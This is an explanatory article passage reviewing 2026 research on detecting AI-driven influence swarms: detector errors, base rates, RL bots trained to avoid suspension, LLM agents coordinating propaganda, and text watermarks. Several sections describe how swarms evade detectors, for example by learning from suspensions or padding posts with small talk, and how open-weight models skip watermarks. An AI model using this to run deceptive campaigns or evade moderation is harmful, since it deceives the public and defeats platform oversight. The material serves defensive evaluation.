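The quiet campaign is also closer to an AI swarm as the *Science* policy forum describes it. The fake parent posts about school places and dentists for eight months, then mentions the tram a few times. But residents chatting in a local group probably repeat one another less than news channels covering the same war do, so a few similar posts might stand out. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test personal accounts, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

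### Who gets flagged by mistake?

To compare errors, the researchers set each detector's threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the fake channels. The meaning detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of real channels against campaigns posting four messages a day, but 16.6 per cent against the quiet campaign in which each channel used its own voice. In the quiet campaign, the mistakes affected some political groups more than others.

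| Group of real channels | Wrongly flagged by the meaning detector, quiet campaign |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Iranian-aligned | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The detector had no information about anyone's politics. It flagged channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same official outlets, and such channels are more common in some political groups than in others.

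The wording detector produced a different pattern. During the war, it flagged 62.5 per cent of Israeli channels and 8 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli figure represents only five of eight channels, and the researchers call the rates for small groups indicative. Even so, the choice between two reasonable detectors changed which side looked like a disinformation campaign. A platform could adopt either one in good faith and still face a justified complaint of bias, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis want anyone who uses these detectors to report errors separately for each community.

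### How much similarity is normal?

Every detector depends on an estimate of what independent people would do. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares four such estimates, called null models. Suppose two tram opponents share the same article within three minutes of each other, around 8.15 on a Tuesday morning. How suspicious this looks depends on which coincidences the null model allows for.

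- The simplest model assumes that people might act at any moment in the whole period under study, so a three-minute gap looks remarkable.
- A second model allows for the dates between which each account was active.
- A third also allows for daily habits. If both people always post on the way to work, the gap is less surprising.
- A fourth allows for the popularity of the article. If half the city shared it that morning, the gap means little.

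The researchers applied all four models to 26 influence operations that Twitter had taken down, looking separately at seven kinds of action, such as reposting a message or using a hashtag. Under the simplest model, the theory classed 84 per cent of the combinations of operation and action as easy to detect. The figure fell to 36 per cent under the model that allowed for popularity, only because that model defined coincidence differently.

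The stricter models flag fewer ordinary users by mistake, but they also miss some real coordination. None of the four accounts for both daily habits and popularity, which would be necessary to judge the two tram opponents fairly.

Iannucci and colleagues also worked out when a group is too small or too faint to find. Each pair of accounts gets a p-value, *p*, the probability that independent accounts would act so close together. The pair's score is −ln *p* − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. The signal strength, μ, is the average score among the coordinated pairs. For a group of *k* accounts among *n*, no test is reliable if μ falls below approximately the smaller of

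√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)) and √2 × *n*/*k*².

No test is reliable below this limit, in the sense that the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss always add up to at least 0.34. Tests that a computer can run in reasonable time generally need a signal stronger than this limit.

Suppose 50,000 accounts discuss local affairs in the tram city. If 500 of them belong to the contractor, the limit is about 0.14 by the formulas, and fast tests work from about 0.28. At that strength, a typical coordinated pair looks barely more suspicious than two strangers, but there are nearly 125,000 such pairs, and the small differences add up. If the contractor has only 50 accounts, the limit rises to about 0.53, and fast tests work only from about 4.6. The typical pair would then have to match so closely that a match that close would occur by chance about once in 260 tries.

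These figures assume a uniform group and a network in which every pair can be compared, so they are a guide to scale, not a forecast. They imply that detection works best against large swarms, which are the main concern in the *Science* policy forum.

In theory, combining four independent signals of equal strength would halve the threshold. The gain was smaller in the Twitter data, because a typical pair of accounts overlapped in only one or two of the seven kinds of action, and different parts of an operation did different things. Combining the data also made it harder to identify the right accounts.

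The methods found an unusually dense cluster of accounts in nearly every dataset, including most of those where the cluster matched the real operation no better than a random selection of accounts would. Iannucci and colleagues conclude that a dense cluster is not, by itself, evidence of coordination. They cite an earlier study in which apparent cooperation between different states' operations no longer had statistical support once the researchers added ordinary users for comparison.

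### Tests on operations that platforms caught

Other 2026 tests used traces that do not depend on wording. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, including Menczer, 2026) measured how much an account's habits change over time. The method turns an account's history into a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply, with others for pauses and types of content. It then cuts the string into sessions and measures how much each differs from the one before.

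Genuine users tended to change moderately. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because an operator had given an old account a new purpose. Accounts in the same influence operation changed in similar ways.

The researchers compared this method with three older ones on the fox8 botnet and on 32 influence operations from Twitter's archives. The scores below are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision with recall, the share of all campaign accounts that the detector finds.

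| Method | fox8 | Average of 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Posting times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Same reposts | 0.99 | 0.53 |

Two of the older methods detected the fox8 botnet almost perfectly, even though ChatGPT wrote its posts, because its accounts reposted the same material and were active at unusual hours. Writing differently hides a network only if its accounts also behave differently, and the older methods did much worse on the operations with more varied tactics.

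The classifier scored 0.88 when it was trained on accounts already labelled as fake or genuine and then tested on the one account left out. This resembles searching for the rest of a campaign after investigators have caught part of it. The score is a weaker guide to whether the method could discover a campaign that nobody suspects.

Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, tried that harder task on 26 operations. They gave their detector no labelled examples, because tactics vary so much that what works on one campaign may not work on another. The detector combined five signals: hashtags, links, reposted users, reposted messages and posting times. It kept a connection between two accounts only if randomly reshuffling the data rarely produced one as strong, then scored each account by how many signals connected it to the same other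 account. The median AUC was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

Adding a sixth signal, the app through which each account posted, raised the median to 0.64. The improvement was modest but appeared in every campaign except the Cuban one. Running many accounts requires software, which leaves traces regardless of what the accounts post. In one Russian operation, activity through four differently named apps rose and fell in the same hours. The accounts using those apps reposted both real newspapers and fake local ones, and a single operator apparently controlled them.

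Outside researchers can no longer run this test, because X has removed the app information from the data it provides. X presumably still knows which software connects to its service. Some of the best evidence of a swarm may therefore be visible only to the platform, which makes the independent tests a poor guide to what a determined platform could detect.

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared what accounts wrote with how they acted, using data on 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. A classifier that used only patterns of action, such as starting a thread or replying, reached an F1 score of 94.9 per cent (averaged over fake and genuine accounts), against 91.2 per cent for one that used the text. The gap was widest early on. After three actions per account, the best behavioural method scored 91.4 per cent and the text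 method 74.2 per cent.

This is good evidence that behaviour can expose an account before it has written much. But the accounts date from 2015 to 2018, and their most revealing habit was starting discussions and seldom replying. Of the 99, 81 fell into two groups that almost never answered anyone, while the other 18 behaved much more like ordinary users. This clue may not last, because AI agents can hold conversations without people having to write every reply.

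All these tests on real operations are biased, because the labelled accounts are ones that a platform caught. Iannucci and colleagues found that the crudest null models recovered the known operations best, which suggests that those accounts made little effort to imitate ordinary timing. Operations that hid better may be missing from the data. The scores therefore probably overstate how well a detector would find a careful swarm, even before the swarm's agents start learning from the detector.

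### Rare swarms and common mistakes

A detector that looks accurate in an experiment can flag mostly the wrong accounts on a real platform, because swarm accounts are likely to be rare. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts belong to swarms. The platform's detector finds 80 per cent of the swarm accounts and wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of the others, which was the meaning detector's worst false-positive rate against the louder Telegram campaigns. It would correctly flag 8,000 accounts and wrongly flag about 300,000.

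| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In a swarm | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Genuine | 99,990,000 | about 300,000 |

Fewer than three in every hundred flags would be correct. With the 16.6 per cent error rate from the quiet campaign, the platform would wrongly flag more than 16 million people.

For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most one in about 12,500 genuine accounts. The Telegram experiment had only 195 real channels, too few to measure such a low rate. Even an error rate of 0.3 per cent means less than one misclassified channel per test.

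This problem is hard to see in many published scores. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested their method on equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts, which is sensible for comparing methods but makes fakes thousands of times more common than in this example. Their detector misclassified about 6 per cent of accounts in the fox8 test. If it misclassified the same share of genuine accounts on the imaginary platform, it would wrongly flag about six million of them.

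A platform can make fewer mistakes by acting only on groups of flagged accounts, since random errors should be scattered. But the errors in the Telegram data fell on real channels that resembled one another, so a test that looks for groups would still pick them out. The platform can also require a second, unrelated kind of evidence, such as shared software.

### Real movements act together too

Suppose the tram also has genuine opponents. The day before the council vote, a residents' association emails its 500 members, asking them to post that evening and giving them suggested wording and a link to its petition. By eight o'clock, hundreds of accounts that rarely discuss politics have posted nearly the same text and the same link. Detectors that look for matching text, links or timing would all flag the association, but they might all miss the contractor's swarm, whose accounts share none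 of these.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that malicious AI coordination is hard to tell from grassroots activity, which also tends to come in bursts. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that viral trends and memes lead people to act alike without any plan. When they analysed tweets about the 2019 British general election, they called the suspiciously similar accounts "coordinated" but not "inauthentic", because the data could not show whether the accounts were genuine.

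Pacheco and colleagues examined tweets from before the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest cluster they found on one October day contained 404 accounts whose tweets called for stricter gun control. An app called Backfire Trump had posted them on its users' behalf. The accounts were certainly coordinated, and software wrote the messages. But no analysis of hashtags can establish whether real people had signed up and understood what the app would do, so it can't distinguish manipulation from an automated petition.

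Checking for bots does not resolve such cases either, because people can run a deceptive campaign by hand and honest campaigners can use software. In two of the three case studies where the researchers could estimate how automated the accounts were, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that an account belongs to a swarm. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious clusters by hand, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that none of the detectors they tested should be used without human review. They suggest looking beyond the content of posts to each account's history, its changing position in the network and the direction of influence. A channel persuaded by a campaign may look just like a member of it, but it will have taken up the message later.

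Reviewers could also rank cases by reach and put off those where nobody outside the cluster reads its posts. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how tweets spread in the British election data, while some state-backed operations spread material as effectively as the best-connected users in their networks.

Under the *Science* proposal, companies would promptly disclose the accounts they flag. If a company published every flag in the example above, it would cast public suspicion on about 300,000 genuine users to expose 8,000 fake ones. It would do less harm if it told account holders first, published only after a reviewer had confirmed the coordination and found evidence of deception, and allowed appeals.

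In the tram case, a reviewer would ask who was behind the posts and whether they had hidden their involvement. The association could answer by showing the reviewer its email and putting them in touch with a few members. The contractor would have to fake evidence that its 500 invented residents were real, and the reviewer would check it.

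## What happens when the swarm learns to avoid the detector?

An operator can learn about the detector from every suspension. Suppose the tram contractor does not know what the platform looks for, and has 100 spare accounts. Twenty post the same link, 20 post within the same five minutes, 20 use the same wording, 20 follow one another, and 20 do none of these things. A week later, the platform has suspended 18 of the accounts that posted the same link and almost none of the others. The contractor stops having its accounts post the same link, and the platform's unchanged software no longer catches them.

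An AI swarm could run such tests continuously, by the same trial and error it uses to find persuasive messages. Schroeder and colleagues write that attackers "will inevitably adapt", for instance by training swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots campaigns.

A platform could make its decisions harder to learn from by delaying suspensions or removing accounts in large batches. The operator then can't tell which behaviour exposed the fake accounts, but those accounts stay active for longer. The *Science* proposal that companies promptly disclose flagged accounts could instead help operators learn to avoid the detector, because they would find out sooner which accounts it had flagged.

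### Bots trained against a detector

In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied bots that had learned to avoid suspension. Their data come from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a platform built for research because the large commercial ones ban bots. Of the 305 accounts, 80 were bots and 225 belonged to people recruited in the United States. Only 86 of those people used the platform actively, and 32 did so every day.

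Four programs controlled 20 bots each. Each program promoted one position, such as a wealth tax or the safety of genetically modified food, and decided when a bot should post, like, follow or do nothing. The programs had learned to make these decisions through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward or penalty for the result. They received rewards when their bots gained human followers or moved other accounts' sentiment toward the program's position, and penalties when a detector suspended a bot. They trained on simulated users before interacting with real ones. Each program started with five active bots and kept 15 in reserve to replace any that the platform suspended.

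Detectors trained on older data did poorly against these bots. BotBuster, which combines several models, had an F1 score of 0.86 on a standard collection of Twitter accounts, but the same version scored 0.58 on DartPost. The score of the detector the bots had practised against fell from 0.80 to 0.56.

Unfamiliar data, rather than the bots' training, may explain much of the drop in the detectors' scores. DartPost was a new platform with new users and topics, and the experiment had no comparison group of bots that hadn't learned to hide. BotBuster's score also fell about as far as that of the detector used in the bots' training, although BotBuster had played no part in it.

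### What users noticed

At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected of being bots. La Gatta and colleagues pooled these reports, giving more weight to people who were better at spotting bots. The pooled reports had a precision of 0.67, higher than that of any detector before retraining. Their recall was 0.51, and 38 of the 80 bots were never reported.

Several reports against the same account were better evidence than one. Bots made up 47 per cent of accounts with one report, 63 per cent of those with two and 86 per cent of those with four, although only seven accounts had four. People also noticed different bots from the ones the software flagged. They agreed with the detectors only about as often as expected by chance, which is a good reason to combine user reports with detectors.

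But these figures probably overstate the accuracy of ordinary user reports. The researchers paid bonuses for accurate detection and calculated each participant's weight from the true list of bots. A platform would have to estimate reliability by auditing past reports. When La Gatta and colleagues simply counted every reported account as a bot, precision was 0.58. Participants received no feedback and did not measurably improve over the five days. On a real platform, a swarm could also file false reports against its opponents.

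### Does retraining help?

La Gatta and colleagues next retrained the detectors on accounts from the experiment. They repeatedly trained each detector on four-fifths of the accounts, with the correct labels, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They also tried several ways of combining the detectors with one another and with the human reports.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
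| Flagging every account | 0.513 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| BotBuster before retraining | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.582 |
| Pooled human reports | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
| Best single detector after retraining | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 |
| Weighted mix of retrained detectors | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
| The same mix plus human reports | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |
| "Meta voting" by detectors and people | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.801 as printed |

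Retraining clearly helped, but adding human reports to the mix made little further difference. With or without the reports, the mix found about 54 of the 80 bots. Including them raised precision from 0.83 to 0.87, which means roughly three fewer false alarms.

The table could mislead a reader partly because bots were so common in the test. One of the older detectors flagged every account and still achieved a precision of 0.513, so about half of the accounts must have been bots. It also had the best F1 score of any method before retraining, even though it did not distinguish bots from humans.

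As the previous section showed, precision falls sharply where fake accounts are rare. The best mix wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the genuine accounts in the test. If it had the same error rates on a platform where one account in 100 is a bot, only about 6 per cent of its flags would be correct.

The other problem is that the best result La Gatta and colleagues report, an F1 score of 0.801 for meta voting, is inconsistent with the precision and recall printed for it. An F1 score always lies between precision and recall, but both are below 0.75 here, and together they give an F1 of about 0.74. Averaging over several rounds of testing cannot explain the difference, because an average of F1 scores is never higher than the F1 score of the average precision and recall. At least one of the three figures must be wrong. If the F1 score is wrong, meta voting did slightly worse than the best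 single detector, and the recommendation to adopt it loses most of its support.

A platform would also lack the correct labels that made this retraining possible. La Gatta and colleagues tested a more realistic method, updating the detectors each day using only information revealed on earlier days. Training on users' reports improved the F1 score by up to 20 per cent, though it sometimes made a detector worse. Training on the detector's own confident predictions raised the score by at most 3 per cent and once lowered it by 7 per cent, probably because the detector was being trained on its own errors.

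All the retraining used recorded data from bots that had already finished posting, so the bots could not respond to the improved detectors. The experiment is therefore evidence that a platform can retrain its detectors to recognise a swarm's most recent behaviour, but it did not test how long the improvement would last.

### Rehearsing against artificial swarms

Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors with agent-based simulation before a real attack, because platforms cannot inspect how somebody else's swarm makes decisions. In this kind of simulation, many software agents follow their own rules and researchers watch what the group does. The artificial network would copy a real platform's connections, posting rhythm and ranking system.

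The agents can be very simple. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, modelled accounts that post messages and reshare what appears in their feeds. Kiowa County Press' *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views* describes the three tactics the researchers compared. Fake accounts could post deceptively appealing content, flood the network with messages, or infiltrate a community by getting its members to follow them. Menczer, one of the researchers, wrote in Stuff that infiltration was "by far the most effective".

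*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), an early version of this work, explains why. In its model, each message has a quality and an appeal, and users are most likely to reshare the most appealing messages in their short feeds. Bots post messages of zero quality. The average quality of what people saw dropped abruptly once humans followed about 1 per cent of the bots. Above that level, making the bots' posts more appealing made little difference, because low-quality messages already filled so many feeds.

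Targeting influential people did not help the bots much either. When infiltration was above 1 per cent, this tactic did less damage than choosing followers at random, because the bad messages collected in a few popular accounts' feeds and left other users' feeds cleaner. In the tram case, the model would predict that the fake parent's months of small talk, which win ordinary followers, matter more than a sensational post or a reply from the mayor.

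The 1 per cent threshold is specific to this model and does not establish a safety limit for real platforms. The simulated users have no opinions and never grow suspicious or unfollow anyone. The model measures the quality of the messages in circulation, not what people believe.

### What language-model agents add

Newer simulations replace these simple rules with language models, so that agents write posts and decide how to respond. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues used 50 such agents in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025). Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, and 40 played ordinary users based on real Twitter profiles. The researchers ran each of three settings three times.

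| | Operators know only the goal | They also know their teammates | They also agree strategies every five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reshares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of operators' posts (ordinary agents: 0.61–0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators reshared (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The agents coordinated almost as much when they simply knew who was on their team as when they held strategy meetings. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports consistent results from a later version with 500 agents. If this holds outside the simulation, investigators who look for commands passing between accounts may find none, because the agents would not need any.

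It is less clear how much of the coordination was spontaneous. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in the appendix they describe the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The setting in which operators knew only their goal is better evidence of spontaneous coordination, though even there the operators could recognise one another by a hashtag that nobody else had at the start.

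The table is fairly encouraging for defenders. The operators wrote alike and reshared the same posts about three times as much as ordinary agents did, which is what coordination detectors look for. But no detector was suspending them, so they had no reason to hide. The DartPost bots had a reason to hide, but they chose from a short list of actions and could not discuss strategy. A harder test would penalise language-model agents for each account they lose.

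### IO Factory and its "directional lift"

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of these simulations. Its software simulates a whole influence campaign, from studying the audience to revising the plan. Schroeder, Cha and Kunst co-wrote both this paper and the *Science* article.

The simulation has three kinds of agent. Civilians are the ordinary users whose opinions the researchers track. Operators run public accounts for the campaign. A manager guides the operators privately and never posts. The simulation repeats a short cycle.

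1. An agent sees a limited part of the platform, such as recent posts from accounts it follows.
2. A language model proposes one action for it, and the software checks that the rules allow it.
3. If the action is a post, it may appear in some civilians' feeds.
4. When a civilian encounters the post, another language model judges how relevant and persuasive it is, and which side it supports.
5. A formula turns that judgement into a change in the civilian's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10.

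The formula multiplies seven numbers:

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Here *p* is the judged persuasiveness of the post, *τ* the civilian's trust in its source, *u* a weight for that civilian, *r* an allowance for having seen the post before, *λ* a general rate of opinion change, *d* the direction of the message, and *γ* the judge's confidence. If persuasiveness is 0.5, trust 0.6, the general rate 0.1, confidence 0.8 and the other values 1, the civilian's opinion moves by 0.024 points. The researchers choose the general rate, and doubling it to 0.2 would double the movement.

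Opinions can drift even without a campaign, so Olejnik and colleagues ran each simulation twice, with and without the operators and their manager. Directional lift is the difference between the two:

*L* = *q* × [(change with operators) − (change without them)]

*q* is 1 if the campaign's goal is to raise a score and −1 if the goal is to lower it. If trust in public institutions falls by 0.5 points with operators and by 0.2 without them, a campaign against those institutions has a lift of 0.3.

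The main tests used 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, in 13 matched pairs of runs. Lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia, 0.132 for support for eating insects and 0.336 for lowering trust in public institutions. These differences were statistically significant, so the operators reliably shifted the civilians' opinions. A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software could work at that size, but it was not used to measure lift.

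Lift measures how far a campaign moves simulated people under rules written by Olejnik and colleagues, which makes it useful for comparing campaigns under the same rules. The researchers state that it does not estimate real-world persuasion, so a lift of 0.336 doesn't mean that a real swarm would lower public trust by 3 per cent. Lift also doesn't measure whether a detector would notice the campaign. The researchers leave platform moderation and other defences to future work, so they have not yet used IO Factory for the stress-test that the *Science* article recommends.

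Results can also depend heavily on the topic. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, researchers put 80 AI agents among 200 simulated people to argue against the majority view. Opposition rose by 33 percentage points on capitalism and by half a point on feminism. Without the AI agents, support for capitalism was 89 per cent, the largest majority of the four topics, which fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that a weak consensus is easier to overturn. Perhaps the language model playing the people responded more to one set of arguments than to the other.

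### A simulated crowd that is too uniform

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested detectors in a simulated version of Telegram, where all of them failed. A language model ran 100 channels, each based on a real channel's past posts, language and habits. Another 20 official and state-run channels posted their real messages at the original times, so that news could reach the simulated ones.

In the real data, the meaning detector had ranked every fake channel in a paraphrased campaign above the real ones. In the simulation, its AUC for the same kind of campaign was between 0.58 and 0.61, not much better than guessing. To catch 80 per cent of the fake channels, it had to flag more than half of the 120 other channels.

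The main reason was that the simulated channels were far too similar to one another. With no campaign present, a typical simulated channel had a similarity score of 6.1, about 40 times the score of 0.14 for the same channels in real life. All the agents were reacting to the same news through the same language model, so the whole platform looked like one coordinated campaign.

The fake channels also hid their campaign messages among more ordinary posts, about 45 a day instead of 10, while the number of campaign messages stayed at four. This alone could have protected them. If only the campaign messages matched, the scoring formula would give each fake channel a score of about 0.4 over a week, roughly the same as the real channels that most resemble one another. An operator who learned this from suspensions could have a model write more small talk at very little cost.

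The artificial background caused much of the detection failure in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's study, so the result does not show that detectors are useless on real platforms. Orlando and colleagues' simulation could mislead in the other direction. Its ordinary agents wrote much less alike than its operators did, so a detector tested there would probably look excellent. Before trusting either result, a platform would need to know how alike its genuine users' posts are. Those posts may become more alike as people use chatbots to write them.

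### What a trustworthy stress-test would need

Each kind of test so far leaves out something important.

| Test | Ordinary users | Could they react to the campaign? | What could the attackers learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonakaki and Ioannidis, real Telegram data | Real channels | No | Nothing, as each campaign followed a fixed plan |
| La Gatta and colleagues | Paid volunteers | Yes | How to avoid one detector, but not the retrained ones |
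| Antonakaki and Ioannidis, simulated platform | AI agents | Yes | Nothing, as the campaign messages were fixed |
| Olejnik and colleagues | AI agents | Yes | How the campaign was going, with no detector to avoid |

A better test would first match the simulation to real data, including how much genuine users differ from one another. Antonakaki and Ioannidis adjusted their simulation until it produced almost exactly the expected number of messages, but its channels were still far too similar. They recommend routine checks on how similar unconnected accounts are, how often agents discuss the main topic, how widely posts spread, and whether a classifier can tell simulated posts from real ones. In their own simulation, a classifier could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.96.

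The simulation's builders should then test it on events they did not use to adjust it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set up their simulation with data from March to May 2025 and tested it on the following three months, which included the war between Iran and Israel, without telling the agents that a war had begun. The simulated channels' daily attention to the conflict rose and fell much as the real channels' did, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the war, real channels posted 10.6 times as much about the conflict as on a typical day the week before, while simulated channels posted only 2.2 times as much. A detector adjusted to the simulation might have mistaken the real surge for an attack.

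The attackers should also be people with their own incentives, working separately from the team that runs the detector. They would have a fixed number of accounts and would see only what a real operator sees, mainly which accounts get suspended. After each round of suspensions, they could change tactics. The defenders would not know when a campaign was running, and some rounds would have no campaign, so that false alarms would count against them. Repeating the exercise with different language models would show whether the result is specific to one model. Orlando and colleagues, Olejnik and colleagues, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis each used a single model for their main results.

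Such a test could measure the attacker's costs, which are the main concern of the *Science* policy forum. A detector that catches 90 per cent of a swarm on Monday is of limited use if the operator loses 100 cheap accounts and evades detection by Friday. A more informative result would be the number of accounts the attackers lost for each week their campaign survived, along with the number of genuine users the defenders suspended.

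Publishing all the materials from a detection study would help the next attacker. Antonakaki and Ioannidis released their detector code and results but withheld the campaign texts, and they share the software that generated those texts only with researchers who ask. Stress-tests of a real platform would need a similar arrangement with independent auditors, since a swarm operator who could read the full results would learn which behaviours to change without losing any accounts.

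## Would labels on AI-generated posts expose a swarm?

Swarm detectors compare the behaviour of many accounts. A label on each AI-generated post could be a shortcut, since readers and moderators would see at once that software had written it. But people use "AI label" to mean three different things.

- **A machine mark** comes from the AI system, which builds a hidden signal into whatever it produces.
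- **A poster's disclosure** comes from the person or company that publishes the content and states that AI made it.
- **A swarm warning** comes from a detector, which infers from an account's behaviour that it probably belongs to a coordinated group.

Suppose a tram contractor's swarm includes a fake parent, a fake football fan and a fake baker, and the parent complains about roadworks outside the school. A machine-readable mark could show that a particular company's model wrote the complaint, and an honest disclosure would show much the same. Neither would reveal that the three accounts are working together. Only a swarm warning addresses that, and its accuracy depends on the detector behind it.

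### How a watermark hides in text

A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word. The best-known watermarking method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, relies on this freedom. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into marked and unmarked words, then makes the marked words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, because the division changes at every step and the model is often choosing between near-equivalents such as "big" and "large". Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the marked words.

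The detector then calculates how far that count exceeds what chance would produce:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

*T* is the number of words checked, *g* is the number of marked words among them, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary that is marked at each step. An ordinary text should contain about *γT* marked words. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that number, so *z* counts how many standard deviations the text is above the expected figure. (Real systems count tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

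Suppose a watermarking scheme marks half the vocabulary at each step and raises the share of marked words in the model's output to 70 per cent.

| Text | Marked words expected by chance | Marked words found | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-word post | 20 | 28 | 2.5 |
| One 400-word article | 200 | 280 | 8.0 |
| Ten 40-word posts, counted together | 200 | 280 | 8.0 |

A score of 8 almost never happens by chance, but a score of 2.5 is much weaker evidence, because about one in 120 ordinary 40-word posts would contain at least 28 marked words by luck. If people wrote a million such posts in a day and the platform flagged every post that scored 2.5 or higher, it would wrongly flag about 8,300.

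Pooling an account's posts solves much of this problem. If the fake parent writes 40 words a day with the watermarked model, the evidence is overwhelming after ten days. If a person writes half of the posts, the share of marked words falls to about 60 per cent and *z* falls to 4. That is still fairly strong evidence, since only a few dozen accounts in every million would reach that score by chance.

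A platform could also pool posts from a group of suspicious accounts, but the result would be harder to interpret. If the watermarked model wrote one 40-word post for each of the contractor's 500 accounts, *z* for the pooled posts would be about 57. If the posts instead came from the 500 members of the residents' association, 50 of whom had asked the same chatbot for help with their wording, about 52 per cent of the words would be marked and *z* would still be 5.7. That result would correctly show that some members used a chatbot, which is no reason to suspect them of anything.

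### The exemption for short posts

In practice, many short posts may carry no watermark to pool. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives AI companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's marking rules. It exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary, *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026). A company could follow the code and still leave all of the fake parent's 40-word posts unmarked.

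The independent experts who drafted the code explain that current methods often cannot watermark such short texts with even basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall as the methods improve. The exemption makes sense for judging a single post, but a platform looking for swarms loses weak evidence that would have become strong when combined across an account's posts.

The code also suggests that an AI company could keep a searchable log of the text its system produces. An exact match in the log would identify a 40-word post much more reliably than a watermark would. But logging is optional, and the drafters warn of costs and privacy risks. A simple log would also miss a post that the operator had reworded.

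Ordinary readers may be unable to check text for a watermark. Because the results can mislead, companies may restrict their text-watermark detectors to verified experts, including regulators, fact-checkers, journalists and independent researchers. The code doesn't name social media platforms among these experts, but it encourages companies to make detection available within them.

Watermarks are also harder to check because each company's watermark generally needs its own detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

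### Signed records for images and video

Image and video files can carry metadata, which is information stored alongside the content. An AI system can use metadata to record that it made the file, and when. It then computes a short digital fingerprint of the content and the record, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the content or the record, the check fails.

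C2PA, an industry standard for such records, also lets cameras and editing programs add their own signed entries. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reads the EU code as encouraging publishers to use this format if they want to add more detail.

The signature protects the record against forgery but not against removal. A screenshot of a signed picture is a new file with no record attached, and it looks no more suspicious than any other picture without metadata. The code therefore requires AI systems to mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the pixels or sound, which is harder to remove.

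Watermarks on AI-generated images could help platforms spot fake profiles. An operator with 500 invented residents needs 500 faces. If those faces come from a commercial image generator, the platform could check each profile picture for a watermark when the account opens. A watermark would not prove bad intent, since plenty of people use AI-made avatars, but it would be a good reason to look more closely at an account whose picture supposedly shows a real resident. The fox8 botnet would have passed this check because its operator used stolen selfies.

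### Operators who run their own models

All of these marks depend on software that the AI company controls. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The operator then controls the program that chooses each word or saves each picture, and can leave out the step that adds a mark. Developers can try to train a watermark into the model itself, but an operator may be able to remove it with further training. A moderator can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing mark, because the post may have come from a person or from an AI system that doesn't add one.

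Menczer nevertheless argued for wider watermarking in his February 2026 essay in Stuff. He pointed out that operators now have more powerful models, while platforms have relaxed moderation and pay for engaging content whether or not it is real. His laboratory's own bot-detection tool, Botometer, had also failed to tell the fox8 accounts from human ones, as had AI models trained to recognise AI-generated text. Such "forensic" detection, which looks for AI content without relying on a mark, is optional under the EU code, whose drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the legal requirements.

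If nobody can reliably recognise AI text afterwards, an alternative is to mark it when it is generated. This would help most against operators who use commercial services, as fox8's did. OpenAI can see what such customers ask ChatGPT to write, but platforms and outside researchers usually can't. A shared watermark would give them some of the same evidence.

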